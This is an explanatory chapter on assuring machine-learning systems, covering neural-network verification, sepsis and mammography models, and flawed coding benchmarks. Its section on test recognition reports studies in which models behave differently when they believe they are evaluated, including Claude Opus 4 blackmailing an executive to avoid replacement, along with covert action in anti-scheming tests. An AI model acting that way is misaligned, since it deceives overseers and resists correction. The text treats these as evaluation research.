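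This is a rare case of a learned component with something close to a specification. The table already held an answer for each situation on its grid, and the inputs are physical quantities, so people could write down what the networks should do. One requirement is that "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and approaching, with both aircraft flying fast. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can cover every value between the grid points.

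Verifiers at the time could handle only tiny networks, some with 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. It starts with values that may break the rule "output = max(0, input)" at some units and repairs them one at a time. Only after repairing a unit five times does it split the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. It often had to split on only about a tenth of the units, because bounds settled the rest.

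The team tested ten claims, including these:

| Claim | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is not the best advice | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
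| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Refuted |

The two claims failed for different reasons. The 35 networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. The team later judged this acceptable, so that claim had been too strict. The last counterexample revealed a real fault, a disagreement between the network and the table that simulations had already suggested. The developers planned to retrain the network.

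Even if Reluplex had proved all ten claims, it would not have shown that the aircraft stay apart. Whether they do depends on how both aircraft move after each piece of advice, which Katz and colleagues left for later work. Verification researchers now hold a separate competition for such questions, which Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe as covering the closed-loop behaviour of systems that contain networks, where each output affects the next input.

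### The 2025 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led at the University of Illinois and uses bound propagation with sloping lines together with branch and bound. A problem counts as solved if the tool either proves the claim or finds a counterexample. These are some of the winner's results:

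| Network | Adjustable numbers | Claims | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten claims from 2017 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | Output range, robustness, and steady change with the input | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes leave the label alone | 125 of 200 (62.5%) |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The same | 129 of 200 (64.5%) |
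| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | The same | 175 of 200 (87.5%) |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The same, for between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

Progress on ACAS Xu has been fast. In 2017, Reluplex took more than four days to prove the score-limit claim for 41 networks. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems in at most 116 seconds each.

The winner's own team proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer problems and left out pictures that a basic version of its method could already verify, so the percentages don't estimate how often a verifier succeeds on an ordinary picture. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many adjustable numbers as the vision transformers, yet the winner solved all the VGG16 problems. One likely reason is that changing only a few pixels leaves most units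 firmly on or off. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, complain that verified models are not real models, and point out that language models can have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. They also note that engineers have to verify a model only once, unless it changes. Rerunning the verifier on a changed network the size of ACAS Xu takes minutes, while rebuilding a record of clean test drives takes much longer. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced a seventh competition for July 2026, so newer tools may do better than these figures.

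### The specification gap

Most of the claims about images concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image x, for a distance δ, if it gives the same label to every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most δ. For the vision transformers, δ was 1/255, or one step on the usual brightness scale.

A network can be robust and still give the wrong label. The two vision transformers label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. If the car's detector misses the man with the umbrella, a verifier might prove that the detector also misses him in every slightly altered version of the picture.

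"The detector reports every pedestrian" cannot be stated formally in this way, because X would have to be the set of all pixel grids that show a pedestrian, and nobody can define that set.

Even if engineers prove that a network is robust at every picture in a test set of 30,000, they still have to rely on inference for new pictures from the road. Each proof covers more variations of a picture than anyone could test, but only those in which no pixel changes by more than 1/255. A slight turn of the camera changes the pixels along every edge in the scene by far more than that, so the next picture will almost certainly lie outside all 30,000 sets of variations. The engineers can only infer that the network is probably robust there too, because it was robust at every picture in their sample.

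Several groups of problems in the competition use sets of inputs that are more meaningful to people than small pixel changes. One group concerns camera movement in a room. The claim is that the label stays the same when each pixel varies within the range calculated for that movement. The winner solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. Another group uses a simplified object detector. The claim is that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies a given object when the pixels change slightly. The winner solved 61 of 72 problems. Of all these claims, this is the closest to pedestrian detection, but it covers only given objects in given pictures.

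A more ambitious approach uses a second network to define X. In one benchmark, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A generator trained on such images produces the view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two that represent variation in the surroundings. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs, so engineers can make claims about every position and heading in a range. Several tools solved all 60 of the benchmark's problems. But a proof covers only images the generator can produce. Engineers must also make the domain assumption that the real camera's images will not differ in any important way, and they can support it only by comparing generated images with real ones.

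To verify classifiers that screen questions to chatbots, researchers represented each sentence and several rewordings of it as points, each a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box around those points and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside. The winning verifier proved this for 433 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647. A counterexample may be harmless, since a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence. A proof may also fail to cover a rewording that nobody thought of, since that rewording may lie outside the box.

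The gap is smaller where the inputs are measured quantities and the task has known rules, as with ACAS Xu. Another benchmark uses networks that predict how to run a power grid. The laws of electricity and the equipment ratings define an acceptable answer. For example, the power arriving at each junction must equal the power leaving it. The winner settled 63 of 69 claims that the predictions come close enough to satisfying such constraints.

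### Certificates from random noise

For networks too large for branch and bound, researchers often use randomised smoothing, which gives a statistical certificate. It replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, whose answer is the label the original is most likely to give when random noise is added to every pixel of a picture. Engineers estimate that label by running the original classifier on the picture many times, with fresh noise each time.

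A theorem then guarantees some robustness. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, which follows a normal distribution, and let p be the probability of the most likely label. If p is more than one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every picture within the distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A normally distributed quantity has probability p of falling below its mean plus Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations.

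The theorem is deductive, but nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate it. Suppose the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies "pedestrian". By the 3/n bound, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, which gives R ≈ 2.75σ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, the certificate covers changes up to a distance of about 0.69. The certificate may be wrong if the 1,000 copies are unrepresentative. Engineers can make that as unlikely as they like by demanding more confidence or drawing more copies, but they can't rule it out.

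Randomized smoothing is induction under unusually good conditions. Engineers generate the noise themselves, so the draws are independent and come from exactly the distribution the theorem requires. They can't sample real scenes, such as pedestrians at dusk, with the same guarantee. The method works for large networks because it ignores their internal structure. But the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs for each picture, and it covers only small changes to that picture.

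Some tools in the competition also rely on sampling. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, includes a statistical method for larger networks, for which its developers claim "only probabilistic guarantees". SobolBox tries points spread evenly through X, then searches further from those with the most extreme results. If it finds no violation, it reports that the claim holds. Its description calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". When the organisers allowed for small rounding differences, 437 of its answers in the main track were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with none of the winner's.

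### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Proofs about networks usually assume exact real numbers, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. The usual 64-bit floating-point format cannot store 2^53 + 1, so a machine that rounds down and works from left to right gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. If a network's output is x + 1 − x, then over the real numbers it is 1 for every x, and there is a one-line proof that the output is at least 1. But the claim is false for the machine working from left to right, which outputs 0 when x = 2^53.

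A large network adds up thousands of products, often in parallel and in an order that depends on the hardware. The rounding errors are usually tiny, so they matter only when an output is very close to its limit. In the two-unit network, y is at most 1 and the limit is 1.5, so rounding could not push y past the limit.

However, an attacker can search for cases close enough for rounding to matter. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how to construct images that exploit rounding. It warns that a verifier that ignores rounding gives no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or maliciously designed networks. Reluplex has this weakness too. Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic and corrected the accumulated error when it grew too large. They acknowledge that this does not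 guarantee soundness.

In the 2025 competition, the organisers found for the first time that a counterexample could violate a claim on one machine and satisfy it on another. They published two rankings, one strict and one with a tolerance of one in a million. NNV, which had reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 claims as proved, came first on those problems in the strict ranking but last in the ranking with the tolerance, where 19 of its answers counted as wrong.

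Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. One benchmark consists of 50 false claims, with counterexamples hidden where standard searches tend to miss them. The overall winner found all 50 counterexamples, but second-placed NeuralSAT reported 12 of the false claims as proved, and fourth-placed CORA reported 18. Kaulen and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that other programs can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to make such proofs smaller.

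A proof checker can catch a faulty verifier, but it does not help with rounding if the proof is about real numbers. Engineers can instead use a verifier that accounts for rounding. PyRAT, which came third, does this, according to its developers. Engineers can also avoid the problem by converting the network to whole-number arithmetic. In either case, the proof has to describe the arithmetic of the computer in the car, including the order in which it adds numbers if that affects the result.

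## When does a good test score fail to show that a model meets the need?

A test score measures how well a model's outputs match the answers supplied with the test cases. People need the model to do well on other cases too, and often need a further result, such as patients recovering. A high score can mislead if the cases in use differ from those in the test, if the model relies on a cue that will not help in use, if models with equal scores behave differently on other cases, or if the test marks right answers as wrong. Some language models can also recognise a test, so their behaviour during it may not be typical. The most direct evidence comes from measuring outcomes for people, as a Swedish trial of breast screening did with more than 100,000 women.

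### Distribution shift

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals, offers a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. When researchers checked the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019, the AUC was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

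An AUC doesn't tell a nurse how many alerts to expect. That depends on three other figures from the Michigan study. Patients had sepsis in 6.6% of the stays. The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert, was 33%. Its specificity, the share of other cases that did not, was 83%. For every 1,000 admissions, this gives:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
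| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Staff who responded to all 181 alerts would find 22 patients with sepsis, and the model would miss 44. Doctors gave antibiotics promptly to most of those 22 patients, which leaves about five who might have been treated sooner because of an alert. The model classifies 797 of the 1,000 admissions correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would classify 934 correctly.

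Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from distribution shift. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model from the records of three health systems between 2013 and 2015. A hospital in Ann Arbor in 2018 had different patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

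But Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blames the definition of sepsis. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the health authorities and left out alerts that came after doctors had acted. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong. The two groups measured different things, and the Michigan figure is closer to what a hospital wants to know.

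A model can become less useful when the patient population changes, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If sepsis were half as common, 1,000 admissions would produce about 11 true alerts and 164 false ones, so only one alert in 16 would be correct, down from one in eight.

Covid-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first Covid case to 21% three weeks after it. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. Nobody checked how many of the extra alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and more of them may have had sepsis.

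A British study of breast screening shows the effect of a shift more clearly. Google's system gives each mammogram a score and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score is above a threshold. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set the threshold with data from 2016, then ran the system at two London screening services in 2023 without letting it affect anyone's care. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms, but the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

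This is possible because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner raises every score by the same amount, the order doesn't change, but more of the healthy women score above the threshold. In the older data, the system had recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer scanner and 6.3% of those screened on an older one by the same manufacturer. After about two weeks in London, Kelly and colleagues adjusted the threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

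In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, one that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions at four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the new version's specificity at Michigan was 83%, the same as the old version's in the earlier study. At that study's rate of sepsis, 41 of every 1,000 patients would have it, and the model would raise about 25 true alerts and 163 false ones. The new version therefore catches nearly twice the share of cases that the old one did, with about as many false alarms, although the two studies defined sepsis differently.

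To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 out of 100 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. Measured performance also still depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared the new version's scores at a group of Massachusetts hospitals with three established definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

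### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training and test data but has little to do with what people want the model to detect. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many research groups trained models to recognise the disease in chest scans. Scans were scarce, so the groups combined collections from different places. The Covid scans came mostly from adults, but some groups took their non-Covid scans from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A model can score well on such data by distinguishing adults from children, but in use it might then classify almost any adult as having Covid.

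The usual test, which splits one combined collection of data into training and test sets, doesn't reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, because the same shortcut is in both sets. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies in detail and judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data.

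The first Epic model seems to have relied on a shortcut too. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adult patients, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The researchers calculated how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it, using predictions from different parts of the stay:

| Predictions included | Sepsis patient scored higher |
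|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. The researchers think the model picked up signs of this suspicion from the records, which would explain why it did little better than chance before the doctors acted.

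Moving this model to a new hospital might not expose its shortcut, though it would for the Covid models. Doctors everywhere order blood cultures for patients who may have sepsis, so the order remains a good cue, but it comes too late to help. To find the problem, the Michigan researchers had to ask when a doctor could use a prediction and discard any information the model had received after that point.

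The evidence for the second version is mixed. In the study at four health systems, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to check for sepsis. Under the definition used to train the model, Dutta and colleagues found no drop for predictions made before antibiotics or cultures, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for those made before the first lactate test.

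### Underspecification

Two models can have the same test score and differ in cases that the test barely covers. D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), and they introduced it with a simple model of an epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.6 and D is 2.5. Both pairs fit the case counts from the first weeks equally well, however many counts are collected in those weeks. But 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and only 6% at the peak of the second.

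Two networks with millions of adjustable numbers can score equally well on a test and still perform differently on other data. Engineers usually start training from random numbers, and a different start produces a different model. D'Amour and colleagues trained several models this way to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models did about equally well on the usual test set, but their results varied much more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

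In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All of them got between 83.6% and 84.8% right on the standard test. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

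Later studies differ on how reliably a better test score predicts better performance on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many image classifiers and found that those with better test scores generally did better on shifted data too. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney et al., 2023) found cases where models with better test scores did worse there. In such cases, a team that always keeps the version with the best test score would choose a worse one for use.

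Setting a separate required rate for each condition, as Kuwajima and colleagues proposed for pedestrian detection, would reveal some of these differences, but only in conditions that someone thought to list.

### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of how well language models repair software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real project. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair. Its solution passes if the changed code passes the oracle, a set of hidden tests, most of which the project's programmers wrote.

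*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One test imports a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. One description mentions a single fault in a mathematical routine, but the tests also cover two others that the programmers had fixed at the same time.

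OpenAI selected these 138 problems because they were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But even if all the other problems are sound, the roughly 82 faulty ones the audit found make up 16% of the 500. A model that couldn't guess the missing details would score at most about 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%.

Models could sometimes supply the missing details because they had seen the answers in training. The projects are public, and developers train language models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorisation, each reproduced parts of some original repairs. Because the faulty tests lowered scores and the memorised answers raised them, nobody can work out a model's real ability from its total score.

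OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, and later retracted the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by software agents and a researcher found 200 of the test's 731 public problems broken, while human engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, puts the share of unsolvable problems at 15 to 24%.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile reached 80.3%, or about 587 problems. By the lower count of broken problems, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken problems had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models passed by copying solutions from the projects'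 recorded history.

The programmers wrote the hidden tests to check one particular repair, and they do that. The fault arose when researchers reused the tests as a specification for every possible repair.

### Models that recognise a test

While working on a SWE-bench problem, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior". This was correct, although nobody had shown it the tests. If a model can distinguish a test from real use, it may behave differently in the two, and then its test results are not a fair sample of its behaviour. Volkswagen did something similar with hand-written software, programming diesel cars to detect an emissions test and control their exhaust properly only during the test. A language model could learn such behaviour in training without anybody intending it.

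Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to identify which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, while people reached 0.92. Those models were asked to look for tests, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked unprompted that it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations in one set of automated tests, according to Anthropic's 2025 system card for the model. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, had seen such remarks from Claude Opus 4.6 so often that it did not think its preliminary tests gave much evidence about the model's alignment either way.

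A model can behave very differently when it says it is being tested than when it says the situation is real. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers, gave Claude Opus 4 the role of an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test.

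Suppose a model misbehaves in 6.5% of the runs it classifies as tests and 55.1% of the runs it classifies as real use. Suppose also that it recognises 80% of its tests and never mistakes real use for a test. Testers would see misbehaviour in 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 55.1 ≈ 16% of runs, less than a third of the rate in real use. More tests of the same kind would make the 16% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in real use.

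The two rates don't prove that recognising the test changed the behaviour, since the runs may have differed in other ways. Schoen and colleagues (2025) looked for a causal effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Their training greatly reduced how often OpenAI's models acted covertly against instructions. But the models also acted covertly less often when they were made more aware of being tested, and more often when they were less aware, so the researchers could not rule out that this awareness caused part of the improvement.

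Researchers disagree about how much this undermines test results. Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to the suspicion of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found more misbehaviour in some tests, but still considered the model an improvement on its predecessors. It concluded that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic. That is a reasonable response if models are reacting to contrived stories, and the blackmail scenario was certainly contrived. It is less reassuring if models keep getting better at recognising tests, because testers then have to keep making the scenarios more realistic. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, so a lack of such remarks doesn't show that it was unaware.

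### A trial that counted cancers

Researchers in Sweden tested AI support in breast screening by following what happened to the women. In the MASAI trial, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

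The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Nobody can count these on the day of the screening, so the researchers followed the women for two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results. The table also includes the number of cancers found at screening, from an earlier analysis that Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviews:

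| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The trial aimed to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, and the researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the trial narrowly met its aim, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases", but chance could easily produce the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without.

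The rise in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, also needs careful interpretation. With AI, sensitivity was 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers occurred per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some might have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have done any harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor this overdiagnosis.

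Researchers could not have answered the trial's question by measuring the AI system's accuracy alone, because the result also depended on the radiologists, who might have trusted the system too much or ignored it. Kelly and colleagues could only simulate such a change with their British mammograms. They estimated that replacing the second reader with AI would find at least 17.7% more cancers and save 32% of reading time. But the simulation used decisions from readers who had worked without AI, so it could not show how they would have read the scans with AI.

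People do not always benefit from an accurate model. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital that looked only at GPT-4's own score would have expected a large improvement in its doctors' diagnoses.

Random assignment makes the MASAI comparison fair, because the two groups differed only by chance apart from how radiologists read their mammograms. But applying the result elsewhere is an inference from observed cases to new ones. The women were Swedish, and another country may have different scanners or less experienced radiologists. The threshold that was wrong in London shows how much such details can matter. The results also came almost five years after the first woman was screened, and a hospital that buys a newer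 version of the software has no trial of that version to rely on.

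## How is a case made for a system that contains both kinds of component?

Whoever decides whether the braking car may go on the road has a proof about its controller and test results for its detector. Engineers combine the two in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. If the argument concerns safety, they call it a safety case. The conclusion of an assurance case can be no more certain than the weakest claim it depends on, which for this car is probably the claim about the detector. Engineers can depend less on that claim by adding a monitor or a second detector, but the addition helps only when it doesn't fail on the same occasions as the original detector.

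In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) traces the use of safety cases to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The practice has since spread to railways, aviation, medicine and cars.

### A small case for the braking car

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claims. Engineers usually draw it as a tree with the main claim at the top. The main claim has to be one that evidence could support, which rules out "The car never hits a pedestrian". A more modest claim covers a dry road, speeds up to 15 metres per second and pedestrians who do not move towards the car:

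| | Claim | Support | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car fails to stop in time in at most 2 encounters in 10,000 | Claims 2 to 6 | Deductive |
| 2 | The controller's code commands full braking when the detector reports a pedestrian in the car's path within 30 m | Proof of the code against its specification | Deductive |
| 3 | The car's computer runs that code correctly | Build records and the processor's history | Inductive |
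| 4 | The detector fails to report a pedestrian from 30 m in at most 1 encounter in 10,000 | 30,000 test encounters without a miss | Inductive |
| 5 | The brakes act too late or too weakly in at most 1 encounter in 10,000 | Trials on a test track | Inductive |
| 6 | Nothing else can prevent the car from stopping in time | A search for hazards by experienced engineers | Inductive |

The step from claims 2–6 to claim 1 uses the earlier calculation of stopping distances, which shows that the car stops in time if the detector, controller and brakes all work correctly. Given claims 2, 3 and 6, only a missed pedestrian or a braking fault can cause a failure. The probability of at least one of these is no more than the sum of their probabilities, 2 in 10,000. This holds even if the two are not independent, so the step is deductive.

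### Should the reasoning be deductive?

Hawkins describes safety arguments as "mostly inductive in nature" and bases them on a model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in the 1950s. In Toulmin's model, data support a claim through a warrant, which is a reason to think the data are relevant to the claim. The arguer can qualify the claim with a word like "probably" and list exceptions. An engineer arguing this way could leave out claim 6 and say the car is probably safe because the team has dealt with every known hazard.

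John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, thinks this is too lax. In *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015), he separates evidential steps, which go from evidence to a claim, from reasoning steps, which go from claims to another claim. Evidential steps are unavoidably inductive, so engineers have to judge when the evidence is strong enough to accept a claim. But he wants every reasoning step to be deductive, for two reasons.

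An assurance case is usually too large for anyone to grasp as a whole, so reviewers need to check its steps separately. They can do this with a deductive step, but an inductive step leaves a gap between its premises and its conclusion. If the gap is insignificant, the engineers could have called the step deductive. If something elsewhere in the case fills the gap, reviewers can't check the step on its own.

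His other reason is that nobody can tell how large the gap is. Adding some missing assumption would make the step deductive, and engineers should write that assumption down if they know it. Otherwise, they can't say how doubtful it is.

*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) shows how such steps can go right or wrong. If three parts of a system take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, the whole takes at most 10 if the connections between them add no more than 1. Safety doesn't combine in this way, since an aeroplane can be unsafe even if its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe.

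Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, gives the main objection to making safety arguments deductive. Most safety arguments have two premises, that engineers looked for hazards adequately and that they dealt with all those they found. The conclusion is that they have dealt with all the hazards. An accident from a hazard they overlooked would refute the conclusion without refuting either premise. Changing the first premise to "the engineers have found all the hazards" makes the argument deductive, but Graydon thinks this would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction".

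Rushby agrees that the argument as a whole remains inductive, but denies that moving the induction is a trick. Once completeness is a separate claim, the engineers have to support it, for instance with evidence of how they searched for hazards and how often the same method has missed them in the past. Some philosophers say that even scientific laws have endless unstated exceptions. For example, a metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature, unless something rigid encases it or someone is hammering one end flat. Rushby again answers that engineers should state the assumptions they rely on and give evidence that these are enough.

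Graydon is right that this does not make the conclusion any more certain. Evidence that a list of hazards is complete is usually weak, because a team has no record of what it overlooked. But Rushby's rule does affect what reviewers see. The designers of the Airbus that crashed at Warsaw assumed that both shock absorbers are compressed whenever the aircraft is on the ground. If they had been required to defend that assumption as a separate claim, a reviewer might have asked about landing on one leg in a crosswind.

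### Searching for reasons to doubt

In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the accident review, concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. Hawkins reports that he called the actual one "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The safety researcher Nancy Leveson blames confirmation bias for many poor safety cases. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

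Rushby proposes a stricter standard, taken from the theory of knowledge. For example, Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. If she learned this, she would no longer have good grounds for her belief. Philosophers call such a fact a defeater, and a justified belief with no defeaters indefeasible. Rushby asks that engineers be unable to imagine any new information that would make them withdraw their assurance case.

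If the engineers tested version 4 of the detector but installed version 5, the mismatch would defeat the evidence for claim 4, and more tests of version 4 would not fix that. Rushby wants engineers to eliminate every defeater of this sort. He treats the limited number of tests differently, because all testing is incomplete and engineers can respond by testing more or claiming less.

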